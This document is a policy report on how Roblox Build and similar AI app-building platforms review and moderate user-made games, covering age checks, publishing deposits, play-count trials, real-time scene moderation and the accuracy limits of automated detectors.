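# Governing platforms where users direct AI to build games and apps

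## How a typed request becomes a published game or app

Several companies now offer services that build software from a plain-language description. A person types what a game or app should do, an AI model writes the code and often makes the artwork and sound, and the service puts the result online where strangers can use it. The person needs no programming skill and may never look at the code.

The model developer is the company that trains the AI model. The platform is the company that offers the building tool, hosts the finished software, or does both. The creator is the person who directs the AI, mostly through prompts, which are written requests to an AI system. The people who use the finished software are players if it is a game and visitors if it is an app or a website. Each of these parties has some chance to stop a harmful result, but some have a much better chance than others.

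Roblox, a gaming platform that opened in 2006, has the longest record to draw on. Its users make the games that other users play, and many of them are children. It hosts more than 40 million player-made games, according to *Speculators Inside the Slop Factory* (Nielsen and Chia, 2026), an interview study of Roblox creators. *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* (Takahashi, 2026) reported an average of 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That was up from 123 million in the previous quarter but down from 152 million a year earlier.

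For most of those 20 years, making a Roblox game meant learning Roblox Studio, the company's editing program for desktop computers. In July 2026 the company announced Build, a tab in its mobile app where a user types a request and gets a basic playable game. Public testing began in New Zealand on July 28.

### Following one request through Roblox Build

In its launch announcement, Roblox (2026) gave the example of a creator who asks for "a cozy adventure game set in a dense forest". Before typing the request, this creator has to pass an age check, which uses facial estimation, an identity document or a parent's confirmation rather than a stated birth date. Build is open to users aged 9 and older, though the limit may vary by region.

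Roblox can first intervene when the creator sends a prompt. *Create games with Build*, Roblox's guide for creators, lists three grounds for refusing a request: the platform's content rules, the age setting of the creator's account, and copyright or other intellectual property. Build usually suggests an alternative when it refuses, and the guide advises creators to make the idea more original and try again. This is sensible help for a child who has asked for a famous cartoon character, but it also lets someone with worse intentions keep trying different wordings, limited mainly by the number of free prompts per day and their willingness to buy more with Robux, the platform's currency.

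If the request goes through, the models produce a draft with rules of play, characters, scenery and sound. A model may itself decline to produce something if its developer trained it to, so the model developer also has some influence over the draft. In the first months, the draft was probably simpler than the phrase "adventure game" suggests. According to the guide, Build made only 2D and 2.5D games (flat graphics, with or without some impression of depth) and worked best for simple types such as clicker games and side-scrollers. The dense forest would likely have been a backdrop to run and jump through.

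The creator then plays the draft and asks for changes, such as slower enemies or a timer, and each message counts as another prompt. Before publishing, the creator can also send a private link to as many as 10 friends, who need Roblox accounts and must be at least 9 years old. These friends are the first people besides the creator who might notice a problem or be exposed to one, because Roblox describes its safety check as part of publishing.

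Publishing takes a single tap. Roblox described "robust safety checks" in its announcement, but its guide offers creators a "quick safety check" and then "No approval process, no waiting." Both descriptions could fit a good automated scan, but the second leaves little room for a person to look at the game before it goes live. The restricted audience limits the damage from a missed problem. By default, only age-checked players aged 16 and older can open a Build game, anywhere in the world. A creator who wants younger players has to apply to Roblox Select, a catalogue of games that have passed a longer review.

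Under these two age limits, a 10-year-old in New Zealand can publish the forest game to older teenagers and adults around the world, but the child's own classmates cannot open the published version unless it gets into Select. The limits protect young players from unreviewed games but do less to protect young creators, whose audience is made up of older strangers.

After a game is published, Roblox decides how many people come across it. It ranks games made with Build alongside all its other games, based on how well they keep players coming back. A bad game that ranks low reaches few players but stays on its creator's profile. Players can report problems they find, and Roblox can restrict the game or take it down.

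The creator can keep changing the forest game through the same chat while people play it. Roblox presents this as a convenience, which it is for honest creators, but does not specify in its guide whether every later change goes through the safety check again. This matters because, without another check, a creator could publish a harmless game and make it harmful the next day.

Each Build game has exactly one creator, and Roblox saves the history of that person's prompts. Both should make it easier to hold someone to account, but neither is guaranteed to last for the life of the game. If the creator edits the game in Roblox Studio, that version permanently becomes an ordinary Studio game and loses its Build status.

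### One company in several roles

Roblox is the platform at every step of this sequence, since it offers the tool and hosts, ranks and polices the game. It is also partly a model developer, because Build runs on a mixture of open-source models and models that Roblox trained itself, including Cube, which turns a prompt into 3D objects for games. Roblox did not name the open-source models in its announcement. If Roblox runs them on its own servers, as companies that adopt such models commonly do, the organisations that trained them never see the forest request and cannot block the answer, so they could act against harmful output only before they released the models.

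Roblox executive Stef Corazza said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Roblox's Stef Corazza*, that the "overwhelming majority" of creators had let the company train its AI on their data. So some of what Build produces probably derives from the work of earlier creators, who have no say over any particular new game.

The roles separate more clearly in Roblox Studio. Roblox (2025) described Studio as a server for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI assistant operate other programs. A creator can connect an outside assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude, and have it work directly in Studio. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* that daily use of this connection grew nearly fivefold between the second quarter of 2026 and late October. Here, Anthropic is the model developer and Roblox is the platform. Any refusal at the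 prompt stage comes from Anthropic's model or from the company that makes the assistant. Roblox would not ordinarily see the conversation, and it may not get a good look at the game until the creator publishes it.

### Three kinds of product

Build is an example of AI creation inside a game platform. The finished game runs on Roblox's engine and, so far, only in Roblox's app, and players need an account. Roblox can therefore set an age limit for a game, change its rank or switch it off for everyone at once. Few other hosts of user-made software have that much control.

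App builders such as Lovable, a Swedish company, and Replit, an American one, turn a written request into a working app or website. They usually host it too, on the open web, where anyone with the link can open it. The result may be a booking page for a hairdresser, a tool for tracking expenses, or a convincing copy of a bank's login page. Visitors generally have no account with the app builder and may not know it exists, so the app builder cannot check their ages or easily warn them. Creators can often move the code to another host, and the app builder can then no longer shut the app down. Lovable and Replit have both relied heavily on other developers' models, so the model developer and the platform are more often separate companies than they are with Build.

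In the remaining kind of product, live generation, a model keeps producing content while people use it. User-made chatbots are the most familiar case. A creator writes a description of a character, and the model composes each reply when a visitor types something. Google's Project Genie generates a 3D world that a person can move around in, producing the scenery as the person moves. Creators in such systems supply something closer to a set of instructions than to a finished work, and most of what a visitor sees does not exist when the creator publishes.

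Roblox also has a restricted form of live generation. In February 2026 it began testing "4D generation", which lets players inside a published game ask for working objects, such as a car they can drive. Players of one game, *Wish Master*, generated more than 160,000 items over six months of trials, according to AlternativeTo's *Roblox launches new AI tool that lets players generate 3D game objects*. At launch the feature could make only four-wheeled cars and objects in a single piece. This technical limit is also a safety measure, because it narrows what players can create. Roblox intends to loosen it until players can ask for any kind of object. Creators have a reason to want that, since the maker of *Wish Master* told GamesBeat's *Roblox creators’ favorite new tools and features in 2026* that players who used the feature showed a 64% increase in play time. However, players who choose to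 try a new feature may already be keener than others.

Closed platforms are also becoming less separate from the open web. Roblox announced a plan in September 2026 to let creators distribute their games as standalone apps for phones, PCs and consoles, according to KSL's *Roblox expands tools to help creators build, distribute games*. Сизов (2026), in *Roblox спрощує створення ігор за допомогою штучного інтелекту*, reported that players would be able to join a game in a web browser through a link by the end of the year. It is not yet clear how many of the Roblox app's controls will apply to games played outside it.

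### The scale by autumn 2026

*A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026) reports that by late November more than 500,000 people had tried Build and had published over 70,000 games with it. Roblox had released it in only a limited number of markets; in September, Сизов listed New Zealand, Serbia and Singapore. That is roughly 600 new games a day since testing began, and about one game for every seven people who tried the tool. The total is less than a fifth of one percent of the 40 million games already on Roblox. The daily rate seems to us more informative for anyone planning review, since it comes from a few small countries and Roblox plans to expand.

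A second, more widely repeated figure is Roblox's own count for October 2026, which Takahashi reported. It found that AI was used "to accelerate game creation" in over 80% of the 100 games where players spent the most hours. That wording would cover both a five-year-old game for which a professional studio had a model draft one script and a game that a model wrote from beginning to end. By the end of September, only one game made almost entirely with AI had reached the top 10 by number of simultaneous players. Most of the 80% are probably games by experienced creators who had some help from AI. Outlook Respawn's *From Text to World* (2026) described the sort of tools they use, including AI agents in Studio that plan and test games.

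Neither figure measures safety. The 70,000 figure counts only published games. It doesn't show how many people played them, how many requests Build refused, how many games Roblox later removed or how many of the creators were children. The two figures also can't be added together, because one counts new games from a beginners' tool and the other counts popular games that made some use of AI.

### Why a game is harder to review than a post

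A moderator can see the whole of a photograph or written post, and every later viewer will see the same thing, but what the forest game displays depends on what the player does. If the game had ten gates that a player could leave open or shut, there would be 1,024 possible arrangements, before counting the order in which the player reaches them, and an offensive image could appear in just one. A creator can also hide something by making it appear only after an hour of play, or only on a certain date. Reading the code helps, but code can fetch text or pictures from elsewhere while it runs.

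Approval also goes out of date, because a reviewer approves one version of the game and the creator may replace it that evening. A platform can review every update, which is slow and expensive when creators make dozens of small changes, or it can review only some and publish the rest unchecked.

Other harms come from how players behave and are not in any version of the code. For example, an adult might ask a child they meet in the game for a phone number. If the game itself is harmless, even a perfect inspection before release would find nothing. Preventing this kind of harm depends on who can enter the game, whether players can talk to each other, and what the platform detects while they play.

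All of this was true of user-made games before AI. Prompt-based creation makes review harder because there are more games, and their creators cannot read the code and so cannot vouch for it. Live generation makes review harder still, because a reviewer can test the model and its filters but cannot inspect content that does not yet exist. AI can also do some of the checking. Roblox's testing agents play through a game automatically and can try far more paths than a human reviewer would have time for. So far, though, Roblox has offered them to creators for finding bugs and confirming that a game works as intended. A harmful game could pass these tests, because its creator may have intended the harm.

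## Review before a game or app is released

Roblox requires more than a quick automated scan before a creator's game can reach players under 16. Creators have had to verify their age or identity, put money at stake and wait while older players try the game. Roblox announced these requirements in April 2026, began applying them in four countries in May and extended them worldwide in June. It has since relaxed them several times, and by early December they were much easier to meet than at launch.

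### What a creator has to do to reach children

Suppose the 10-year-old who made the forest game wants to let classmates play it. Roblox requires an account in good standing, so that people it has penalised cannot keep publishing to children from the same account. Since they could open a new account, Roblox also verifies the creator. Adults show a government identity document, and creators under 18 go through a facial age estimate. Roblox's *New Publishing Requirements & Evaluation Process for Games* (2026) explains that verification makes it more certain that a real person is publishing the game.

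The document check is stronger than the face scan. It identifies an adult creator, while the scan gives Roblox only an approximate age, which is less help in recognising a teenager who returns after a ban. As late as August, Roblox required every creator who wanted to reach children to provide an identity document or link a parent's account (Roblox, 2026). Dropping that requirement for minors removed a real obstacle for young creators, but it also means a parent may never find out that their child is publishing games to other children.

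The creator must also turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. This makes it harder for a thief to take over a trusted creator's account and replace a game that children already play.

Creators also fill out a questionnaire about what the game contains, which Roblox uses to set the content maturity rating. Players aged 9 to 15 can open games rated Minimal, Mild or Moderate, and younger children can open only those rated Minimal or Mild. The rating is meant to keep children away from content that is acceptable for adults, and it depends heavily on the creator's honesty. In *Experience Questionnaire Update*, a Roblox forum thread about an early version of the questionnaire, someone who appears to be on Roblox's staff wrote that the company was "relying on creators to give us correct information".

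Creators who build games by prompting may answer the questionnaire honestly but wrongly, because they don't know everything the model has added. Our 10-year-old could be unaware that it had put blood effects in a part of the forest that nobody has reached yet. The questionnaire also leaves out anything players bring with them, such as their avatars, according to an unofficial copy of Roblox's rating guide, *Content maturity*. Roblox partly makes up for this by excluding some types of game from the children's catalogues by default. When it introduced the new accounts, it listed social hangouts, free-form drawing games and games about sensitive issues. In hangouts and drawing games, most of what could harm a child comes from other players, so the creator's answers would reveal little.

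Once the creator has also paid a fee or subscribed, age-checked players aged 16 and older can play the game on a trial basis. Roblox's moderation system monitors the gameplay and collects these players' reports, and Roblox reviews both to judge whether the game suits children. The game becomes eligible for younger players after 100 unique plays by "highly engaged" players within 60 days.

To count as highly engaged, a player must have an account of a minimum age, have spent a minimum amount of time in the game, and have recently bought something anywhere on Roblox. Roblox has not published the exact cut-offs. These requirements are meant to stop creators from passing the trial with bots, since each fake player would need a paid purchase. However, one purchase counts towards every game the account plays during the 60 days, so a person who controlled 100 qualifying accounts could in principle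 reuse them for many games until Roblox noticed.

The threshold also sets a minimum amount of testing, and a rough calculation shows how likely that testing is to reveal a hidden problem. In the ten-gate version of the forest game, an offensive image appears in just one of 1,024 arrangements. If each player left the gates in a random arrangement, 100 plays would have about a 9% chance of revealing the image. The 500 plays that Roblox originally required would have had a 39% chance. These figures are probably too low for a popular game, because Roblox also monitors plays that don't count towards the threshold, and most games attract some of these. But a creator who hides something on purpose can make it much rarer than one in 1,024.

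Even a long trial can miss risks to children because the testers are not children. A 25-year-old may not think to report a scene that would frighten a six-year-old, and testers cannot observe how adults in the game would behave towards a child when no children are playing.

### Lighter rules for players aged 16 and over

A creator who is content with an older audience can skip most of this.

| Requirement | To reach players aged 16 and over | To reach players under 16 |
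|---|---|---|
| Account | Good standing, at least 2 days old | The same |
| Verification | Facial age estimate or identity document | Facial age estimate if under 18, identity document if 18 or older |
| Two-factor authentication | Not required | Required |
| Rating questionnaire | One question if the game has no age-restricted content | Full questionnaire |
| Payment | None | Refundable fee or two months' subscription |
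| Trial and safety review | None | Required |

Roblox introduced the single question in October 2026. GameBusiness.jp's *Roblox、ゲーム公開時の質問が最大30問から「わずか1問」に* (2026) reports that creators previously had to answer as many as 30 questions, and that games without age-restricted content can now go live immediately for this audience in most regions. The question asks whether the game contains age-restricted content. If the creator answers "no", the game is labelled "Content May Vary", while a creator who answers "yes" has to complete the rest of the questionnaire, after which Roblox may limit the game to adults. A false "no" could therefore expose 16- and 17-year-olds to adult content, at least until someone reports it.

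We think there is a reasonable case for an open tier like this, because new creators need somewhere to publish and Roblox needs people to try their games before children do. But it relies on 16- and 17-year-olds as unpaid testers of games that have passed only automated checks, and Roblox does not describe it to them that way.

### The publishing fee as a deposit

A creator who wants to reach children can either keep a paid subscription for two consecutive months or pay 1,000 Robux for each game. Roblox returns the fee 90 days after the game becomes eligible for children, or 90 days after payment if it never does. Roblox keeps the money only if it permanently removes the game for severe violations, so the fee works as a deposit for honest creators. Roblox said in *Create and publish games and places* that the fee is meant to make it expensive for bad actors to create many accounts and flood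 the platform with spam.

If a game has a 30% chance of permanent removal, its creator can expect to lose 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 Robux of the deposit. A user who replied to the announcement of the June launch valued 100,000 Robux at roughly $880 to $1,000, which would make the expected loss about $3. A careful creator with a 1% chance of removal can expect to lose 10 Robux, plus the use of the other 990 for about three months. The deposit makes a bad game unprofitable only if the creator expects to earn less from the game than the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it.

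The deposit should discourage people who publish in bulk. Someone with 100 nearly worthless games would have to deposit 100,000 Robux and could expect to lose 30,000, so the games would need to earn more than 300 Robux each on average. Nielsen and Chia described "slop factories" on Roblox, in which creators turn out derivative games as a kind of speculation, and a small cost per game hurts that business more than any other. But a creator who expects to make 5,000 Robux from one harmful game before Roblox removes it would still be 4,000 ahead even if they were certain to lose the deposit. The deposit also does little to deter people who aren't after money, such as an adult who wants to meet children, for whom $10 is trivial.

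The 30% is only an assumption, and the chance of losing the fee is lower than the chance of getting caught. For example, a lazy copy of someone else's game may never count as a severe violation. The fee is also a one-time payment, so a creator who waits until Roblox has refunded it and then makes the game harmful apparently has no money left at stake.

The subscription weakens the deposit further. Roblox priced its Plus subscription at $4.99 a month, and one subscription covers every game on the account. Our bulk publisher could pay about $10 for two months of Plus instead of tying up about $900 in deposits. The publisher would still risk losing the account, since a ban would mean verifying a new one and subscribing for another two months. But creators have to pay only the subscription for each account or the deposit for each game, and they will choose whichever is cheaper.

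Roblox had already tried another financial barrier, a "Robux Spent" requirement announced in late 2025. Judging by its name, it tied publishing to what a creator had already spent on the platform. In its April announcement, Roblox reported that the requirement had reduced the number of violating games in the short term, but that it then saw signs of bad actors trying to get around it. Roblox dropped the requirement and gave no figures for either effect. This suggests that any fixed spending test will become less effective once people have had time to study it. The same could happen to the purchase test for highly engaged players, which is a fair reason to keep the exact cut-offs secret.

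### Creators' objections and Roblox's concessions

In the April version, a subscription was the only way to meet the payment requirement, and creators were furious. The first reply to the announcement, which received more than 3,300 likes, came from a creator who did not want to pay $60 a year to keep several old games going when they already lost money. Another predicted that creators of games with little or no monetisation would now add it to cover the subscription. That would be a perverse result for a child-safety measure, though we have not seen evidence on whether it happened.

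Roblox had already offered six months of free Plus to about 100,000 existing creators. In May it added the refundable fee as an alternative (*Weekly Recap*, 2026). It also clarified that a game would stay available to children after a subscription lapsed unless the creator wanted to update it. These concessions resolved most of the objection about cost, but they were less helpful to creators who could not spare 1,000 Robux for three months, many of whom are likely to be children.

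Creators also complained that the trial would slow the growth of new games. Roblox agreed that it could, but its main defence was that without stronger safeguards it might lose access to whole regions, which would shrink the audience for every game. "Some Roblox everywhere is better than full Roblox nowhere," its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, told creators in an online question session in April, as reported in PCGamesN's *Roblox's age verification checks are "unpopular"*. This is a serious argument for some kind of review, but not for any particular threshold, whether 500 plays, 100 or some other number.

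Roblox has kept loosening its requirement for highly engaged players. At the worldwide launch, Roblox (2026) promised a looser definition of such players, which it expected to let 33% more new games into the children's catalogues each day. In July it cut the number a game needs to stay eligible from 100 to 25 over 60 days, according to Roblox's *Weekly Recap* (2026). The number needed to enter fell from 500 to 100 between August and December. Roblox did not publish evidence that a threshold of 100 would catch nearly as many problems as 500, so it is hard to say how much these changes reduced safety, if at all.

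It also began selling advertisements aimed at the players who count towards the threshold. The advertisements give creators a more predictable way to pass the trial, and the resulting plays are real. But selling them is an awkward response to complaints about having to pay.

We find the objection about games made only for young children the most persuasive. A counting game for six-year-olds has to attract 100 players aged 16 or older who have recently spent money on Roblox before any six-year-old can find it. In the petition *Remove or reduce "highly engaged players" requirement for all ages games*, a developer who started building on Roblox at the age of 10 described the original threshold as a major barrier for small creators with younger audiences. Roblox replied in April that most engaging games attract both older and younger players, while some games meant purely for younger users "may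 take longer". A parent can approve a particular game for their own child, but this only helps families who have already heard of the game.

In the forum thread *Modify the Highly engaged user requirements*, a creator proposed a compromise that would require 250 plays for games aimed at ages 9 to 15 and 500 for those aimed at younger children. Roblox eventually set a single threshold below both figures. This helps makers of children's games more than the proposal would have, but a game for five-year-olds now needs no more testing than one for 15-year-olds.

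### Expedited review

A creator can also skip the threshold by paying for an expedited review. The refundable fee was 100,000 Robux when the option launched in June. By December it had fallen to 50,000 Robux, or about $440 to $500 at the forum user's exchange rate. Roblox designed the option for studios that need to know their release date in advance, for instance because they have booked advertising elsewhere. When the option launched, the review took up to 48 hours. If Roblox finds a minor violation, the creator fixes it and resubmits, and the 48 hours start again.

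The larger deposit is a stronger deterrent because, with the same assumed 30% chance of permanent removal, the expected loss is 15,000 Robux. The deterrent can also last longer under the terms Roblox set out in June, because a game that still has too few highly engaged players after 90 days stays in the children's catalogues only if the creator leaves the deposit with Roblox.

Paying the deposit exempts the creator from testing by players. Roblox can review a game while it is still private, so the first members of the public to play it may be children. The exemption seems reasonable for a well-known studio with a reputation to protect. It is harder to defend for an unknown creator with $500, and Roblox should look at more than the deposit in such cases.

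### App stores as outside reviewers

Roblox sets its own rules for games on its platform, and it loses revenue if it makes them too strict. An app store is a more independent reviewer. Apple checks apps before they appear in its store, and its App Review Guidelines have long barred apps from downloading code that adds or changes features after the review. Apple's approval would mean very little if an app could change afterward. The guidelines make a narrow exception for educational apps that let students write and test code, provided the student can see and edit all of it.

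Apple does not review mini-apps one by one. These are small programs, usually built with web technology, that run inside another app. Apple holds the company behind the host app responsible for them and, in effect, reviews that company's moderation system. The company must filter objectionable material, let people report problems and block abusive users, and keep under-age users away from mini-apps that exceed the host app's age rating. It must also give Apple an index of the mini-apps it offers.

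An app builder's own iPhone app doesn't fit neatly into either of these approaches. It runs code that a model has just written and Apple has never seen, which is what the ban on downloaded code is meant to prevent. But it could also be described as a host for mini-apps, and the app builder would then be responsible for filtering and age restriction. The second reading seems more useful to us, because a ban would mostly push the same software into the phone's web browser, where Apple doesn't review anything.

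Most of what people make with Lovable or Replit is on the open web, where creators can publish without outside review, so any checking before release is up to Lovable or Replit. Roblox games currently run inside an app that Apple has already approved, but Roblox plans to let creators distribute them as standalone phone apps. Each of those apps would have to pass an app store's review.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

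Suppose the forest game passes its trial in October, and its creator keeps changing it through chat every afternoon. Roblox checks the owner's eligibility each time they publish, which confirms that the same verified account is responsible. It also requires a new questionnaire if an update changes any of the answers, but the creator has to notice that an answer has changed. When Roblox adds questions, creators need to retake the questionnaire only if they think the new ones apply to their game, according to Roblox's *Important Updates*. Roblox's published rules do not describe sending an updated game back to older players for another trial.

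The requirement to keep 25 highly engaged players is an ongoing check, mainly on whether people still play the game. In answers that a user reposted in the fan-forum thread *Roblox has done it again*, Roblox said that games without an active community or creator are more likely to have safety problems. This is plausible because an abandoned game has nobody to fix it and few people to report it. However, a popular game would easily pass even if its creator had just added something harmful.

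It would be more realistic to repeat the full trial only after changes that could introduce a new kind of risk, such as letting players talk to each other or loading pictures from outside the game. Repeating it after every small edit would be impractical and would punish creators for fixing bugs. The platform's software could look for changes that call for a new trial by comparing the new version with the approved one. This would work best in a tool like Build, where every edit passes through Roblox's systems and the prompt behind it is recorded.

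Sometimes the platform's standards change while the game stays the same. In August 2026, Roblox began restricting games that rewarded younger players for watching endless autoplaying clips (Slashdot, *Roblox Is Cracking Down On Games That Reward Kids For Doomscrolling*, 2026). One of them, *Steal an Egg*, gave players in-game benefits for watching TikTok-style videos. Children were already playing these games, and a reviewer who checked the feature a few months earlier might have had no rule for rejecting it.

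## Moderating a game while people play it

A game that passes every check before release can still become offensive during play, because players bring their own avatars, drawings and conversation into it. Roblox (2026) reported that avatar updates alone peaked at 274 million a day in the first half of 2025. Roblox therefore also checks games while they run, and in 2026 it made large changes to how it does this.

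### Harm that appears only in combination

In traditional automated moderation, a model approves or rejects one item at a time, such as an uploaded picture, a sound or a line of text. This works when an item is offensive by itself, but it fails when approved items become offensive together. Roblox gives the example of two shirts, each printed with two innocent letters, that spell a swear word when a player layers them.

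Reviewers can't practically check every combination of approved items in advance. Suppose players can choose from 1,000 approved shirts, 1,000 approved jackets and 100 approved gestures. Reviewers have examined 2,100 items, but players can combine them in 100 million ways, nearly all of them harmless. Scripts add to the problem because players can use a harmless script to stack harmless coloured blocks into a swastika.

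Items of different kinds can also change each other's meaning. Roblox (2024) described a case in which a model trained only on 3D shapes would approve an avatar and a model trained only on text would approve the accompanying words, even though the two together broke the rules. The company hoped to eventually respond to abuse reports by reviewing the entire game, including its code. The system it launched two years later checks only the scene in front of the players, but does so without needing an abuse report.

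### From a suspicious scene to a closed server

Roblox announced this system in March 2026 and calls it real-time multimodal moderation, because it considers several kinds of content together during play. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) explains that the system captures the avatars, text and 3D objects present at one moment and assesses whether the whole scene breaks the rules. The rollout began with avatars and drawings, according to Fox News' *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case*. Roblox did not list sound among the inputs. According to Roblox (2026), a separate system for voice chat notifies speakers who break a rule and suspends their chat if they do it again.

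A family of AI models then classifies the scene. According to Roblox's announcement for creators, *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026), only two categories, "Discrimination" and "Romance or sex", could lead to a shutdown at launch. Roblox planned to add other serious violations later.

The system acts on a server, which is one running copy of a game with its own group of players. A popular game may have thousands of servers open at once. The system closes a server only after repeated violations. The game blurs, and a notice explains the shutdown and lets players join another server or leave. Closing a server is much milder than removing the whole game, but it interrupts players who did nothing wrong, and the offender can join another server. Roblox acknowledged the disruption and said it would increasingly act against individual players instead.

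Roblox reported about 5,000 server shutdowns a day. It told creators that it was closing "only 0.006% of daily server instances that violate our Community Standards". It almost certainly meant 0.006% of all servers, although the phrase literally means that it left nearly all the offending servers open. The two figures imply about 83 million servers a day (5,000 ÷ 0.00006), which is plausible for a platform with well over 100 million daily users. At that rate, someone who joined ten servers a day would see a shutdown about once every four or five years. But shutdowns are probably concentrated in games where players build, draw or dress up, and the creator of one such game called the platform-wide figure "completely meaningless".

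Creators' main fear was sabotage. One described how a player in a building game could load an offensive structure, get the server closed, join another and repeat until hundreds of servers were closed. Roblox replied that it checks daily for games with unusually many shutdowns and has people review them. It also acts against individuals when it can trace a violation to their avatar or chat messages. It was still developing tools for violations it could not trace to anyone.

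Roblox was also working on a way to send a game's code a warning before a shutdown, and expected to have it ready in the second quarter of 2026. Several creators asked why the shutdowns had to start before the warnings were ready, which seems a fair question. With a warning, a game could delete the offensive structure and remove the person who built it, and the other players could keep playing. But waiting would have left children in servers that Roblox already knew how to identify.

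The announcement included no way to appeal a shutdown. Creators got a chart of shutdowns per day, but at launch they could not see which players or scenes had caused them. An appeal would matter more to a creator whose game kept closing by mistake than to players, who can join another server.

Users can appeal when Roblox punishes them individually. The most detailed figures are old and come from Roblox's *California AB 587 Transparency Report*, which covers July to September 2023. Users made 533,050 appeals and won 5.5% of them. They won 2.3% of appeals about text chat and 15% of those about voice chat. This suggests that Roblox's judgements about voice chat were less reliable, although the difference may also reflect which decisions people chose to contest.

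Even a successful appeal can be useless if it is decided too late. For *Digital Risks and Coping Practices among Roblox Game Creators*, Song, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 20 creators between February and April 2024. One had received a three-day ban for uploading a picture of a dollar bill, and Roblox answered the appeal after the ban had ended. These interviews predate the new system, and the sample is too small to show how common such delays are. But if Roblox replaces server shutdowns with penalties for individuals, more people will depend on the appeals process.

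### What a player's report captures

Roblox also relies on players to report what its automated systems miss. Its older reporting tool mainly used chat logs, which were little help if the problem was something a player wore or built. Screenshots helped, but when several avatars overlapped, moderators could not always tell which account each one belonged to.

Roblox explained its solution in July 2026. When a player opens the report form, the software lists the other players in view, works out where each avatar appears on the screen and saves a screenshot. It locates the avatars by ray casting, tracing straight lines from the viewer into the 3D scene to find what they hit. This takes 3.5 milliseconds on average, so the game need not pause. The reporter can then highlight the offending avatar, and the moderator sees which account controls it.

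A later version does the same for other objects. It copies the parts of the game's data needed to draw the scene and places the reporter inside the copy, where they can select a single sign or flower. The report includes data about that object as well as a screenshot.

The software records the evidence on the reporter's own device because the game's server may not show exactly what that person saw. Someone with a modified copy of the Roblox app could therefore fabricate a scene to get another player punished. Roblox said it compares reports with other signals to catch this, but it did not say how often fabricated reports succeed.

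In March 2026, about 19% of eligible player reports included a visual annotation, and Roblox automatically removed more than 19,000 avatars because of player reports. That is a tiny number compared with the hundreds of millions of daily avatar updates. It may be small because offensive avatars are rare, because Roblox blocks most of them earlier, or because players seldom report them.

A snapshot also cannot capture harm that depends on movement, such as an ordinary gesture that becomes sexual when two avatars stand close together. In July, Roblox planned to start recording a sequence of the scene later in the year. The following month, Rezende (2026), in *Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA 'Observadora' e Moderação Espacial em 3D*, reported that the tool saves the last 20 seconds. Saving those seconds would be an improvement, but the article's details call for some caution because it describes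 the 19,000 avatar removals as daily, while Roblox describes them as monthly.

Better reporting tools don't help if nobody wants to use them. Players who seek out a game for its sexual roleplay have little reason to report it, and children may keep quiet about games they enjoy. Penn State's *Sibling and friend game time key to keeping children safe* describes interviews with 26 children aged 7 to 15, who tended not to tell their parents about every risky experience. One child did not want their mother to know about a game in which players could choose to be a murderer. A child who worries about losing access to a game might be just as reluctant to report it to Roblox.

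### What flag counts leave out

According to Roblox's California filing, users produced about 282 billion pieces of content in three months of 2023, and Roblox flagged 15.2 million of them, or 0.0054%. More recent volumes are higher in at least some respects. PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time* reported about 6 billion chat messages and 1.1 million hours of voice communication a day.

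The low flag rate offers limited reassurance because it covers only harassment, hate speech and extremism. Sexual content is not a separate category in the filing. Almost 90% of the flags were for text chat, and only 5,517 were for "places", the 3D worlds that make up a game, so the filing provides very little information about harmful games. Abuse reports produced 44% of the flags, so the total would have been lower if users had reported less, even if they had behaved no better.

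A flag can also be wrong when most content is harmless. If 1% of the 70,000 Build games broke the rules, there would be 700 bad games. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones would flag 0.95 × 700 = 665 bad games and 0.02 × 69,300 = 1,386 good ones. Only about one flag in three would be right, and the detector would miss 35 bad games.

Automatically removing every flagged game would remove two good games for each bad one. For 90% of flags to be correct while the detector still catches 95% of bad games, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of good games, instead of 2%. People could check the flags instead, which seems practical for new games. At roughly 600 Build games a day, the detector would flag about 18, which would take a reviewer three hours at ten minutes each. Checking every update, or every scene on 83 million servers, would take much more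 work.

The number of flags reveals even less about what a detector missed. Suppose that 5% of the games were bad and that a detector caught only a fifth of them, while still wrongly flagging 2% of the good ones. It would flag 2,030 games (700 bad and 1,330 good), almost the same as the 2,051 in the first example, but it would miss 2,800 bad games instead of 35. The flag rate would be 2.9% in both cases, so someone who saw only that rate could not tell the two detectors apart.

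Human reviewers could tell the two detectors apart by checking a random sample of unflagged games. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about 41 bad games with the worse detector, and probably one or none with the better one. Roblox's filing mentions some proactive human review of content that automated systems had passed but does not give a miss rate.

Roblox has published a few accuracy figures for individual tools. Its *Safety Snapshot* (2025) reported 98% recall for a model that detects attempts to share or obtain personal information in English conversations. Recall is the share of true violations that a detector catches, so it is a suitable measure of misses. Judging the model also requires its false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall.

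According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*, nearly 70% of the possible child-endangerment cases that Roblox detected over a year came from an early-warning system called Sentinel. The figure excludes cases that Roblox missed, so it doesn't measure what share of all cases Roblox found.

Roblox said that human reviewers measure the whole-scene system's false-positive rate every day and that the company aims to close servers only when the rate is low. It did not publish the rate in either of its March announcements. Reviewing shutdowns also would not reveal how many harmful scenes the system had missed.

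Speed makes accuracy harder to achieve. Roblox (2025) reported that its text filters handled more than 750,000 requests a second, and that it compresses its models to keep them fast. Such compression can reduce accuracy somewhat, and a filter that screens a message before it appears cannot use later messages to interpret it.

An independent test of the chat filter suggests this is a serious weakness. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat window in four popular games and collected about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users. Because Roblox filters messages before displaying them, anything harmful in the recordings had already passed the filter. The researchers divided the messages into blocks of 50 and used an AI model to pick out blocks that seemed unsafe. They then checked 440 of those blocks by hand and judged 322 to be unsafe.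 They concluded that the filter caught explicit words but often missed harm that developed over several messages, such as a friendly conversation that gradually turned into a request to meet.

The 440 blocks were not a random sample of Roblox chat, so the study cannot show what share of conversations is unsafe. The AI model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks in a test on hand-labelled data, so some harmful conversations probably never reached the researchers. The recordings also date from 2024 and 2025, and Roblox has since changed both its filters and its rules about who can chat.

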